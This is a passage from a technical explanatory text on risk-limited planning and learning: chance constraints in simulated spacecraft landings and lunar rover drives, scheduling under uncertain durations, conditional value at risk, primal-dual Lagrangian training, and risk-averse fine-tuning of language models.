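The same problem appears in the paper's study of a Mars landing. The simulated spacecraft chooses a landing target in a 2-kilometre square of real Martian terrain at East Margaritifer. It can correct its course by up to 3,000 metres, then 20 metres, then 6 metres, with a random error each time. If it lands on a steep slope or a rock, the mission fails. Otherwise, the landing is judged by how far the rover must then drive to visit its scientific targets, and a shorter drive is better.

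| Risk limit | λ found by the search | Planned risk of a failed landing | Average drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

With the 0.1% limit, the planned risk is only about a sixth of the allowed risk. At a λ of about 800, the best landing site switches from one near a scientific target to a safer one near a different target. No λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, so the search returns the safer site.

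The table also shows a more serious problem with minimizing cost under a risk limit. Under the 1% limit, the planner accepts almost one extra failed landing in every hundred to save the rover 7 metres of driving. Costs here are in metres, so a λ of 725 treats a failed landing as equivalent to 725 metres of driving, which is a lower value than any mission manager would put on a Mars rover. With a penalty of even one kilometre of driving, the planner would have chosen the safer site. The 1% limit rules out worse risks, but this mission also needs a penalty for harm when the risk is below the limit.

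The calculation is practical for a problem with four million possible positions at each step. Across 40 versions with randomly placed scientific targets, the search took an average of 16 rounds and about three minutes. In 100 runs of a simpler version, Ono and colleagues compared the result with the best answer, which they found by checking every option. The error was always within the bound they had proved, and it was zero in 24 runs.

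They also planned a Moon landing with a time limit on the journey and a 10% limit on the risk of failure. A slower trajectory can bring the lander down more steeply, which makes its landing point more predictable. With up to 100 days for the journey, the lander descends at 73 degrees and the rover then drives an average of 648.5 metres. With only 10 days, the best angle is 40 degrees and the average drive is 676.5 metres. The tighter deadline adds 28 metres to the average drive, but the limit on risk stays at 10%. A planner with a fixed penalty for failure could have responded to the tighter deadline by accepting more risk.

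### Schedules with uncertain durations

Some planners deal only with time. A simple temporal network is a list of events with a minimum and maximum time between certain pairs. A probabilistic version adds durations that the scheduler can't control, such as the time it takes to drive through traffic, and gives each one a probability distribution.

Fang, Yu and Williams (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Probabilistic Simple Temporal Problems*, give the example of an underwater vehicle that must sample the water after a volcanic eruption. The eruption is expected about 60 minutes after the start of the day, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The trip takes about 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The vehicle must have at least a 99% probability of arriving within 120 minutes after the eruption, and not before it. It should leave as early as possible so that it is free for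 later missions.

The scheduler divides the permitted 1% of risk between the two durations, which gives each a range. The schedule must work for every combination of values within those ranges. Here, the eruption can come as late as 72.2 minutes and the trip can take as little as 14.4 minutes, so the vehicle leaves after 57.8 minutes.

This is much more cautious than necessary. If the two durations are independent, the time between eruption and arrival has a standard deviation of √(5² + 2²), or 5.4 minutes. The vehicle could leave at 52.5 minutes and still meet the 99% requirement. Leaving at 57.8 minutes reduces the probability of failure to about 0.05%, a twentieth of the limit. The scheduler allows for a very late eruption and a very fast trip on the same day, which is much rarer than either event alone.

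Fang and colleagues tested the method on 1,800 simulated car-sharing scheduling problems, most of which no method could solve. With a 10% limit on the probability of breaking any timing requirement, it found schedules for 161 of them, and these succeeded 90.1% of the time on average. Giving every duration an equal share of the risk produced no schedules at limits of 10% and 20%. A third method, which minimizes the probability of failure, found 186 schedules. Where both the first and third methods found a schedule, the one with the 10% limit finished its last planned event 5.4% earlier.

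*Chance-Constrained Scheduling via Conflict-Directed Risk Allocation* (Wang and Williams, 2015) allows different risk limits for different parts of a plan. In its example, a hotel must prepare room A within 60 minutes, with at most a 2% risk of lateness, and room B within 90 minutes, with at most a 5% risk. Staff clear, vacuum and refurnish each room, but they have only one vacuum cleaner and use it in room A first.

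The program first chooses a maximum time for each task, using only the risk limits. It allows 21, 19 and 16 minutes for room A, a total of 56. For room B it allows 45, 35 and 15 minutes, a total of 95, which breaks the 90-minute deadline. The program adds this conflict to its constraints and tries again, this time allowing 40 minutes for clearing room B, which brings the total to exactly 90. The staff can start vacuuming room B after 40 minutes, by which time they should have finished with the vacuum cleaner in room A. Because the program adds timing constraints only when a plan breaks them, it ran about ten times faster than earlier methods on the car-sharing problems, and it rarely needed more than two rounds.

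Both of these schedulers limit the probability of breaking a timing requirement. In the example with three routes to the shelter, a limit on lateness forced the rover to take the shortcut. That can't happen here because the schedulers choose only when to start each task, and starting to vacuum room B at 40 minutes doesn't make anyone vacuum more carelessly. If a scheduler could also choose a faster way to clear the room that sometimes broke the furniture, the hotel would need a separate limit on breakages.

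A rover needs both a route and a schedule. Lamarre and colleagues describe CLARK (Conditional Planning for Autonomy with Risk), a system that plans paths with p-Sulu and times with PARIS, a 2016 scheduler. They point out that CLARK handles space and time separately. This is a serious limitation for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, because a path that is safe in sunlight can be fatal a few hours later.

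### A drive that must end in sunlight

In the lunar studies, lateness itself can destroy the rover, because its battery runs out if faults delay it in the dark for too long. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023), by the same three researchers, describes how to compute a recovery policy, which gives a rover the best possible chance of reaching safety from wherever a fault has left it, without regard to scientific goals.

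The 2024 paper uses the recovery policy to measure the risk of more ambitious plans. The planner looks for a route that visits as many scientific targets as possible if no faults occur. For each move on the route, it calculates

risk now = P(no fault) × risk after the move + P(fault) × risk when recovering from the fault.

The map's cells are 240 metres wide and faults occur on average once every 5 kilometres, so a straight move to the next cell has about a 4.7% chance of a fault. Suppose the risk is 1% after a move without a fault and 15% when recovering from a fault. The risk before the move is then 0.953 × 1% + 0.047 × 15%, or about 1.7%. If this is above the limit, the planner rejects the move.

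In the main test, the simulated rover had 82 hours to visit up to five targets in Cabeus Crater and reach a safe place with enough energy. Each fault stopped it for 10 hours.

| Plan | Length if no faults occur | Highest risk along the route |
|---|---|---|
| No risk limit | 53.4 hours | 23% |
| 2% limit | 55.9 hours | 1.7% |

The safer plan takes only two and a half hours longer, and both plans finish more than a day before the deadline. The planner without a risk limit took the more dangerous route to minimize travel time between targets, not to meet the deadline.

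With the 2% limit, the rover failed in 1.5% of 10,000 simulated runs and visited an average of about 2.8 targets. A version of the dynamic programming method from the Mars study failed 0.8% of the time and visited slightly more targets on average. However, it took two hours to compute its policy, compared with half an hour for the new method.

The new method's 2% limit does not strictly cap the risk of the whole mission, because the rover makes a new plan after each fault. The initial calculation assumes that the rover will head for safety after its first fault, but the planner first looks for another route to more targets, and this route can carry up to 2% risk of its own. Suppose the first plan has a total risk of 1.95% and assumes a 50% chance of a fault, after which heading for safety would carry a 0.1% risk. If the rover instead continues with a 2% risk after such faults, the total rises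 to 2.9%. The overall failure rate of 1.5% suggests that this did little damage in the main test, but to enforce a strict limit for the whole mission, the planner would have to keep track of the risk already taken.

Lamarre and colleagues also simulated longer drives near where NASA crashed its LCROSS probe, under a 5% risk limit. In each of two runs, the rover visited both targets and suffered six faults. It reached safety in one run and was lost in the other, so the number of faults alone does not determine whether a rover survives.

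### From ground control to onboard planning

Real missions have used risk limits, but people did the checking. According to Ono and colleagues' Mars paper, ground operators decided whether the Spirit and Opportunity rovers needed a course correction before entering the Martian atmosphere. They checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. These are risk limits of 9% and 4%, much looser than the 1% and 0.1% in the simulated landings.

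Operators on Earth can't make every decision for a spacecraft. When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012, the landing took 7 minutes and a signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had to land itself. That year, experts from NASA and universities at a Keck Institute for Space Studies workshop concluded that future missions would benefit from making decisions about risk on board. They proposed the Resilient Spacecraft Executive, a system with chance-constrained planning as a core component. Lamarre and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on this system as one of two demonstrations of CLARK on rover problems.

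The planners in this section have been used much less outside simulation. The Mars and Moon landings, the passenger flights, the approach to the space station and the drives in Cabeus Crater were all simulated. The lunar planner builds on TEMPEST, an older planner that researchers tested on real rovers in the Canadian Arctic and used for surveys in Chile's Atacama Desert, but that version had no risk limit. In 2024, Lamarre and colleagues still described safe planning for long drives through the Moon's permanently shadowed regions as an unresolved challenge.

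### How far to trust the limit

Critics can object that these methods are both too cautious and not cautious enough. They are too cautious because Boole's inequality overstates the risk. In the Mars paper, Ono and colleagues measured by how much on a path-planning problem:

| Risk limit | Failures in simulation | Planner's upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
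| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

This waste is modest, but the underwater vehicle's schedule used only a twentieth of its permitted risk. Erring on the safe side in this way can make an agent late unnecessarily, or lead it to report that no plan meets both its deadline and its risk limit when one does. A designer can reduce the waste by simulating the finished plan and loosening the planner's internal limit until the simulated risk is close to the real limit.

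Wang and Williams reduce the waste in another way, by assuming that the steps are independent. This gains very little when the limit is small. With two tasks and a 2% limit, each task can have a risk of 1.005% instead of 1%. With a 40% limit, each can have a risk of 22.5% instead of 20%, but if the two tasks never fail together, the true overall risk is then 45%.

The more serious objection is that the planner's probabilities may be wrong. When the simulated failure rate closely matches the limit, it shows that the calculation is right, but the simulations usually draw their faults and disturbances from the same model as the planner, so they can't reveal a mistake in that model. One of p-Sulu's paths appears to cut across an obstacle because the planner checks the vehicle's position only once per time step.

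Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, dealt with missing probabilities in an earlier model of a Mars landing. They had a good model of the wind during the parachute descent, but not of the errors in two new landing technologies. They therefore used probabilities for the wind and assumed the worst technology errors within set bounds. The risk limit applies to the probability that the wind carries the spacecraft to a place where those worst errors would make the mission fail. This protects against assuming the wrong distribution for the technology errors, but not against errors outside the bounds.

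Penalties don't avoid this problem, because a planner needs the same probabilities to calculate an average penalty.

How far a lunar rover can drive within a risk limit depends heavily on its fault rate. Suppose a rover can survive three faults on a 5-kilometre drive, but not four. At an average of one fault every 5 kilometres, its probability of four or more faults is 1.9%, which meets a 2% limit. If faults are twice as common, the probability is 14.3%. A designer who can't tell which rate is right can plan for the higher one, but the rover could then drive only 2.5 kilometres within the same limit.

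## Limiting the worst cases with conditional value at risk

Suppose two plans are each late on 5% of drives, one by ten minutes and the other by ten hours. Both meet a 5% limit on the probability of lateness, so a rover planning with only this chance constraint has no reason to prefer the first. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging the delay over a stated share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5% of drives, the average delay is ten minutes under the first plan and ten hours under the second.

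Value at risk (VaR) is the cost at the edge of that worst share. If Z is the cost and α is the worst share, or tail share, then

VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α.

Both plans meet the deadline 95% of the time, so at a tail share of 5% the VaR of their lateness is zero minutes. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, because the VaR of the completion time T is at most d exactly when P(T > d) ≤ α. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) recommend VaR when there is a well-defined failure, such as a collision. They prefer CVaR when bad outcomes are rare but the losses could be large.

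R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that a planner can compute CVaR without first finding the edge of the tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / α.

Here ν is a trial threshold. Raising it by one minute adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(Z > ν)/α from the second. This lowers the total as long as P(Z > ν) is greater than α, so the best threshold is the VaR. For the plan that is sometimes ten hours late, ν is 0 and the formula gives 0 + (0.05 × 600)/0.05 = 600 minutes.

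### A cautious stand-in for a chance constraint

A limit on CVaR also limits a probability. For any threshold ν below the deadline d, the ratio (T − ν)/(d − ν) is above 1 whenever the task is late, so

P(T > d) ≤ E[max(T − ν, 0)] / (d − ν).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α and rearranging gives

ν + E[max(T − ν, 0)] / α ≤ d.

The left-hand side is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimize. Therefore, if the CVaR of the completion time is at most d, the probability of lateness is at most α. In 2006, Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro developed this use of CVaR as a substitute for chance constraints that are hard to solve.

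The CVaR requirement is stricter than the limit on the probability of lateness that it replaces. For normally distributed completion times and a 5% tail share, the average completion time has to be at least 2.063 standard deviations before the deadline, instead of 1.645. This moves the earliest deadline that the steady plan can meet from 12.6 to 13.1 hours, and the erratic plan's from 18.6 to 20.3 hours. A plan that just meets the CVaR requirement is late about 2% of the time, instead of 5%.

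In return, the planner gets a convex problem, in which a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Chance constraints don't guarantee this. Suppose a rover has 100 rock samples and two containers, each with an independent 4% chance of losing its contents. Putting every sample in either container meets a 5% limit on the probability of losing any. Putting half in each raises that probability to 7.8% and breaks the limit, although it makes losing everything 25 times less likely. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the average loss is 80 samples with one container and 51.6 with two, so splitting the samples gives a lower CVaR. In a convex problem, a planner can also improve its plan in small steps without getting stuck at one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

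CVaR also removes a perverse effect of loose chance constraints, which let the erratic plan pass before the steady one at a 10-hour deadline. The average of the worst outcomes can't be lower than the overall average, which is 11 hours for the steady plan and 12 for the erratic one. Both plans therefore fail a 10-hour CVaR requirement at every tail share, and the planner has to report that it has no acceptable plan.

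CVaR adds nothing to a limit on the probability of harm if each drive scores 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. A route that causes harm on 2% of drives has an average score of 0.4 over its worst 5% of drives, so limiting that average to 0.4 is the same as limiting the probability of harm to 2%. To benefit from CVaR, the designer has to measure how bad each outcome is.

### The worst drives on the three routes

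The result also depends on how much of the tail the designer counts. Suppose the penalty is L = 1 for a late arrival and H = 3 for damage. On the careful route, the worst 5% of drives consist of the 0.1% that damage the rover and 4.9% that are only late, so their average penalty is (0.1 × 3 + 4.9 × 1)/5 = 1.04. On the shortcut, all of the worst 5% damage the rover.

| Route | Average over all drives | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | Worst 5%, counting only lateness |
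|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.203 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.210 | 1.80 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Shortcut | 0.170 | 3.00 | 0.68 | 0.4 |

A rover that minimizes its average cost takes the shortcut, and one that minimizes CVaR at 5% takes the careful route. At 25%, the tail includes every late or damaging drive on all three routes, so CVaR ranks the routes as the overall average does, and the rover takes the shortcut again. The switch happens at a tail share of 16.8%. A very small tail share can't distinguish the routes, because all three have an average cost of 3 over the worst 0.1% of drives.

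With a 5% tail, the size of H matters much less. A rover that minimizes its average cost avoids the shortcut only if H is above 3.67L, whereas one that minimizes CVaR at 5% avoids it whenever H is above L. The designer now has to choose a tail share instead of a penalty that must be set carefully, and 5% is well below the 16.8% at which the rover's decision changes.

If the designer measures only lateness, CVaR favours the shortcut at any tail share above 2% and ranks all three routes equally below that. Like a limit on the probability of lateness, it ignores harm. Measuring lateness in minutes discourages routes that risk long delays. On the gravel day, a single penalty for lateness sent the rover along the ridge road. The average delay over the worst 5% of drives is 30 minutes on that road and one minute on the valley road, so CVaR sends the rover through the valley. But CVaR of lateness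 would also send the rover along a rougher, faster road that saved that minute by risking an instrument.

### Keeping track of the cost so far

Chow and colleagues brought CVaR limits into reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Their agent minimizes its average cost while keeping the CVaR of a second cost below a bound. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a safety constraint of the same form.

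The agent runs a batch of episodes, then adjusts three things at different speeds. The threshold ν changes fastest, rising when more than a share α of episodes exceed it. The policy changes more slowly, to reduce the average cost plus a penalty for any cost above ν. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the size of that penalty, changes slowest and rises while CVaR is above its bound. Chow and colleagues proved that this process converges to a policy that no small change can improve, and they also gave a version for chance constraints. In a test on recommending advertisements, their CVaR methods kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

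An ordinary agent can ignore costs it has already incurred, but an agent with a CVaR limit can't, because its penalty depends on the total cost of the whole episode. Suppose the threshold is 10 and one step remains. A steady action always costs 4, while a variable action costs 0 with 70% probability and 10 otherwise, averaging 3.

| Cost so far | Excess over 10 after the steady action | Average excess after the variable action | Lower excess |
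|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| 8 | 2 | 2.4 | Steady |
| 20 | 14 | 13 | Variable |

The agent's position is the same in all three rows, but the best action differs. Chow and colleagues therefore add a variable to the state that starts at ν and decreases with each cost. At the end, the agent incurs a penalty for any amount below zero. The last row also shows that an agent already in the tail stops being cautious and minimizes its average remaining cost.

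In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues use the same bookkeeping to penalize only episodes whose total cost passes a fixed limit. In their example, two of three paths break the limit but earn more reward. A penalty on all costs has to reach 2.6 per unit before the agent mostly takes the third path, but 1.1 is enough when the penalty applies only to episodes that break the limit. One of their versions penalizes the excess over the limit, like the lateness penalty that grows by the minute. They call the matching constraint CVaR, but it limits the average excess over a fixed number, not the average cost of a worst share of episodes.

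### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

A plan that minimizes CVaR at the start can look like a mistake later, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose a fault delays a rover on one drive in 20, and the rover is otherwise on time. After a fault, it can take a slow road or a risky one. The slow road always makes it 60 minutes late. The risky road makes it 30 minutes late nine times in ten and 200 minutes late otherwise, for an average of 47 minutes.

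Before the rover sets off, the worst 5% of drives are the ones with a fault. CVaR is 47 minutes if the rover plans to take the risky road after a fault and 60 if it plans to take the slow one, so the risky road is the better plan. Once a fault has occurred, CVaR covers the worst 5% of the outcomes that are still possible, which is a delay of 60 minutes on the slow road and 200 on the risky one. A rover that recalculates CVaR at this point switches to the slow road. Ordinary averages don't cause such reversals because the average at the start is the average of the averages at the next step, a property that CVaR lacks.

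The rover can keep to its original plan by updating the tail share as it goes. After a fault, every remaining outcome belongs to the original worst 5%, so the share becomes 100%. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, another 2015 paper by Yinlam Chow with different co-authors, applies this idea in a planning method that adds the current tail share to the state. Several later algorithms use the same method, and researchers have applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

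Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in this method. In their example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1 it can refuse a gamble and get 0, or accept it and get −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2 it gets 10 whatever it does. The agent maximizes its average reward over the worst half of outcomes. If it accepts the gamble, this average is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. If it refuses, the average is 0. Choosing at random can't improve on this, although it can help under a chance constraint. The best achievable average is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

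We can see why by imagining an opponent who decides how much of the tail falls in each state. If the agent has committed to refusing, the opponent puts the whole tail in state 1, and the agent scores 0. If the agent has committed to gambling, the opponent puts 40% of the tail in state 1, and the agent scores −14. The faulty method lets the agent choose after seeing the opponent's move. The opponent's best move is then to put 60% of the tail in state 1, where both actions score 4. No real policy achieves that score, because the agent can't both gamble and refuse.

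Dividing the possible tail shares more finely doesn't remove the error. The error can only make the best plan look better than it is, which is dangerous in a safety calculation. The method still gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also confirm that the error doesn't affect methods that track the cost so far, such as Chow and colleagues' algorithms.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows another limitation of the method, which is that one policy cannot serve every initial tail share. In its example, a policy that was optimal for initial shares of 25%, 50% and 75% would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current share of 50%.

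### Learning only from the worst episodes

Even with a correct objective, the agent may learn very little, because a standard algorithm runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst ones. With 400 episodes and a 5% tail share, it uses 20 and discards 380. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same waste in sampling text from language models and reduces it by sampling low-scoring outputs more often.

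Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a worse problem, which they call "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points, though the amount varies widely. A longer path avoids the zone. The short path scores higher on average but has a worse CVaR at 5% than the long path.

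The standard CVaR algorithm learned neither path. During training, its agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these never ranked among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, all of the worst episodes ended without the agent reaching the guard or the target, and each scored −32. Because these scores were identical, the algorithm could not use them to determine which actions were better.

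More training doesn't solve this problem. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst 25% of a policy's episodes all have the same score, an agent learning from the worst 5% has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping this plateau in a million training steps of 400 episodes each.

The CeSoR algorithm makes two changes. It starts by learning from all the episodes in a batch and gradually narrows to the worst 5%. It also samples difficult conditions more often, such as mazes with an expensive guard. With only the first change, the agent learned the short path, and with only the second, it still failed to learn the long one. With both, it learned the long path.

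In a driving game, a car had to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without a collision. CeSoR cut the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other algorithms. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse on this measure than one that ignored risk. In a third test, an agent rented servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surged. The agent that ignored risk normally kept four servers and was slow during surges, while the standard CVaR agent kept eight at all times. The CeSoR agent kept five and added more when needed. However, the method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a real road.

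An agent can instead learn from every episode but give the bad ones more weight. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, by Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, does this with a smooth weighting curve. At its "pessimistic" setting, an episode at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one at the 95th. In six simulated robot tasks, such weightings could reduce the penalties for safety violations while increasing the total reward. Because successful episodes still influence the policy, the agent is less likely to overlook strategies that work, but the method doesn't enforce a limit on how bad the worst outcomes can be.

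### CVaR in language-model training

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each reply. A safety version, Safe RLHF, limits the average harmfulness of replies, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 99 replies have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero.

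In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adapted Greenberg and colleagues' gradual narrowing to RLHF. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts; higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
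|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxicity prompts (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores varied a lot across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. When Chaudhary and colleagues made the model more cautious by narrowing the tail share from 40% to 20%, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 46.3 to 48.6. The scores in the table are averages over difficult prompts, so they don't measure how bad the worst reply to any one prompt would be.

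Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the range of possible replies to each prompt. They train one model that takes the tail share as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining it. In their main tests, they train a model with only 70 million parameters at tail shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then test it at shares in between. The table compares this model with models trained at a single share. Each figure is the average score of the worst replies, taken over the stated share, and higher is better.

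| Training | Safety task, worst 20% | Safety task, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| At 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On film reviews, the model trained at 10% did better on the worst fifth of replies and worse over the worst 80%, which is the expected trade-off of caution. The standard deviations there are 0.19 to 0.26, however, so only the largest gap is clear. On the safety task, the model trained at 10% did better on both the worst fifth and the worst 80%, so caution had no visible drawback. But the safety score measures only harmfulness, and a model could improve it by being less helpful.

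Liu, Wu and colleagues also tried stating the tail share in the prompt of an untrained model. On the safety task, this raised its score over the worst 20% from −2.83 to 0.98, far below the adjustable model's 8.54. Models this small generally follow instructions poorly, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

A designer can also constrain the whole range of outcomes. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim for a model that is no more likely than a reference model to exceed any level of harmfulness. Meeting this aim in full would improve CVaR at every tail share. In their tests, the model they trained was less harmful than one trained with Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar types of prompt, and remained competitive in helpfulness. The constraint they train with is weaker than their aim, because it adds up the improvements at different levels of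 harmfulness and ignores any deterioration. A model could therefore satisfy it through large gains on ordinary replies while its worst replies became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't guarantee that the full aim is met, and they offer a version that gives more weight to the worst replies.

### When CVaR makes an agent too cautious to finish

An agent that minimizes CVaR ignores how often it is late once late outcomes fill the tail. On soft ground, the careful route is late 90% of the time, but the average cost of its worst 5% of drives is still 1.04. The rover therefore stays off the shortcut, as it would under a 2% limit on the probability of harm.

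Now suppose the shortcut causes damage on only 1.5% of drives and is still late on 2%. A 2% limit on harm would allow it. But with damage only three times as bad as lateness, the shortcut's average penalty over the worst 5% of drives is 1.3, so a rover that minimizes CVaR takes the careful route and is late nine times in ten. This improves its worst few drives but raises its average penalty over all drives about 14-fold, from 0.065 to 0.903.

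The Guarded Maze is an even more extreme case. In the worst 5% of trips through the guarded zone, the penalty averages about 76 points, while an agent that never reaches the target loses 32. If the long path were blocked, an agent with perfect knowledge that minimized CVaR would stay where it was, even though the short path through the guarded zone is much better on average. Better training would not change this, because the worst 5% of outcomes are less bad when the agent stays put.

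Designers can avoid most of this by using CVaR as a limit on harm and leaving punctuality as the goal. Suppose nine collisions in ten need one day of repairs and the tenth needs 31, for an average of four. The designer tells the rover to be late as rarely as possible while keeping average repairs over the worst 5% of drives to at most two days. The ordinary shortcut, with a 5% probability of damage, averages 4.0 days over those drives and exceeds the limit. The milder shortcut averages 1.2 days, so on soft ground the rover takes it and is late on 2% of drives instead of 90%. If one collision in a hundred would destroy the rover, and the owner counts that as 1,000 days of repairs, the milder shortcut's average rises to 4.2 days. The limit then keeps the rover on the careful route, although the probability of a collision hasn't changed.

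## Training an agent to respect a risk limit

The planners for spacecraft and rovers calculate risk from a model of the wind, the terrain or the rate of faults. An agent that learns by trial and error often has no such model, so it can only estimate risk by acting and counting how often harm occurs. A designer can still hold it to a risk limit by adjusting the harm penalty during training until the measured rate of harm matches the limit.

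### Adjusting the penalty after each batch

The usual method, primal-dual training, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Measure the share of episodes that ended in harm.
3. Raise the multiplier λ if this share is above the risk limit, and lower it if the share is below.
4. Update the policy to reduce lateness plus λ times harm.

The formula for the third step is

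λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured rate of harm − risk limit)),

where the step size η sets how far λ moves. The maximum stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

The rover with a speed control is late on 20/(1 + x)% of drives when its speed causes harm on x% of them. The limit on harm is 2%, and λ starts at 1. If the rover finds the best speed for each new penalty before the next round, it causes harm on 3.47% of drives at first. With a step size of 0.5 per percentage point, λ then rises to 1 + 0.5 × (3.47 − 2), or 1.74.

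| Round | λ with a step size of 0.5 | Harm | λ with a step size of 4 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.5% | 1.00 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.4% | 6.89 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1.93 | 2.2% | 1.70 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.04 | 2.1% | 3.41 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 2.11 | 2.1% | 1.10 | 3.3% |

With the small step size, λ approaches 2.2, the penalty that matches a 2% limit for this rover. The program finds this value without a model of how speed affects lateness. With the large step size, λ keeps overshooting 2.2 in both directions and never settles.

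Over many rounds of such swings, the average rate of harm is still close to 2%, because the increases and decreases in λ have to roughly cancel out. But the developer deploys only one policy, which causes harm on 0.7% of drives if training stops after round 2 and on 3.3% if it stops after round 5.

With the small step size, though, the rover exceeds its limit in every round shown. At 1,000 drives per round, it suffers damage 123 times, when the limit would allow 100. Primal-dual training raises the penalty only after the measured harm exceeds the limit, so it can't keep an agent within the limit during learning. A developer can avoid real damage by training in a simulator, but then the measured rate of harm is only as accurate as the simulator.

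### Steadier multipliers

Two early methods applied risk limits to agents controlled by neural networks. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update to a small change in the current policy and uses recent data to pick a change that should meet the limit. Reward constrained policy optimization, which Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's multiplier during training.

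The second approach is easy to add to existing software. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that relatively small code changes turn PPO, a popular learning algorithm, into a constrained version called PPO-Lagrangian. Researchers now commonly use it as a baseline on simulated robot tasks.

The multiplier can also oscillate, according to the textbook. The basic formula keeps raising λ for as long as harm is above the limit, even if harm is already falling quickly. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed this with PID control, a standard engineering technique for keeping a quantity such as temperature at a set level. Their update also uses the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances, which reduced oscillation further in simulated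 tests.

Researchers have not fully solved the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier. The instability is worse when a neural network learns a different multiplier for each situation, because a high penalty near a hazard can spread to safe places nearby. With a single multiplier, the step size may not need to be very precise, since training reached the target with a broad range of step sizes in the classifier experiment by Ramirez and colleagues.

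### Keeping track of the remaining allowance

Some dangers build up over a drive. A designer might allow a rover 10 minutes per drive within a metre of any rock, and include the time already used in the rover's state. The rover can then take a shortcut close to a rock if it has used one minute, but has to go around if it has used nine. Jiang and colleagues combine this kind of running total with a penalty that applies only to episodes that exceed the allowance.

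The record matters when the designer wants to limit how often the rover exceeds its allowance. Suppose one route always takes the rover near rocks for 9 minutes. Another avoids rocks on 90% of drives but takes the rover near them for 20 minutes on the other 10%. The second route averages only 2 minutes, so a penalty for every minute near rocks favours it, however large the penalty is. But its 20-minute drives exceed the 10-minute allowance, which the first route never does. If the penalty applies only to drives that exceed the allowance, a large enough penalty makes the rover choose the first route.

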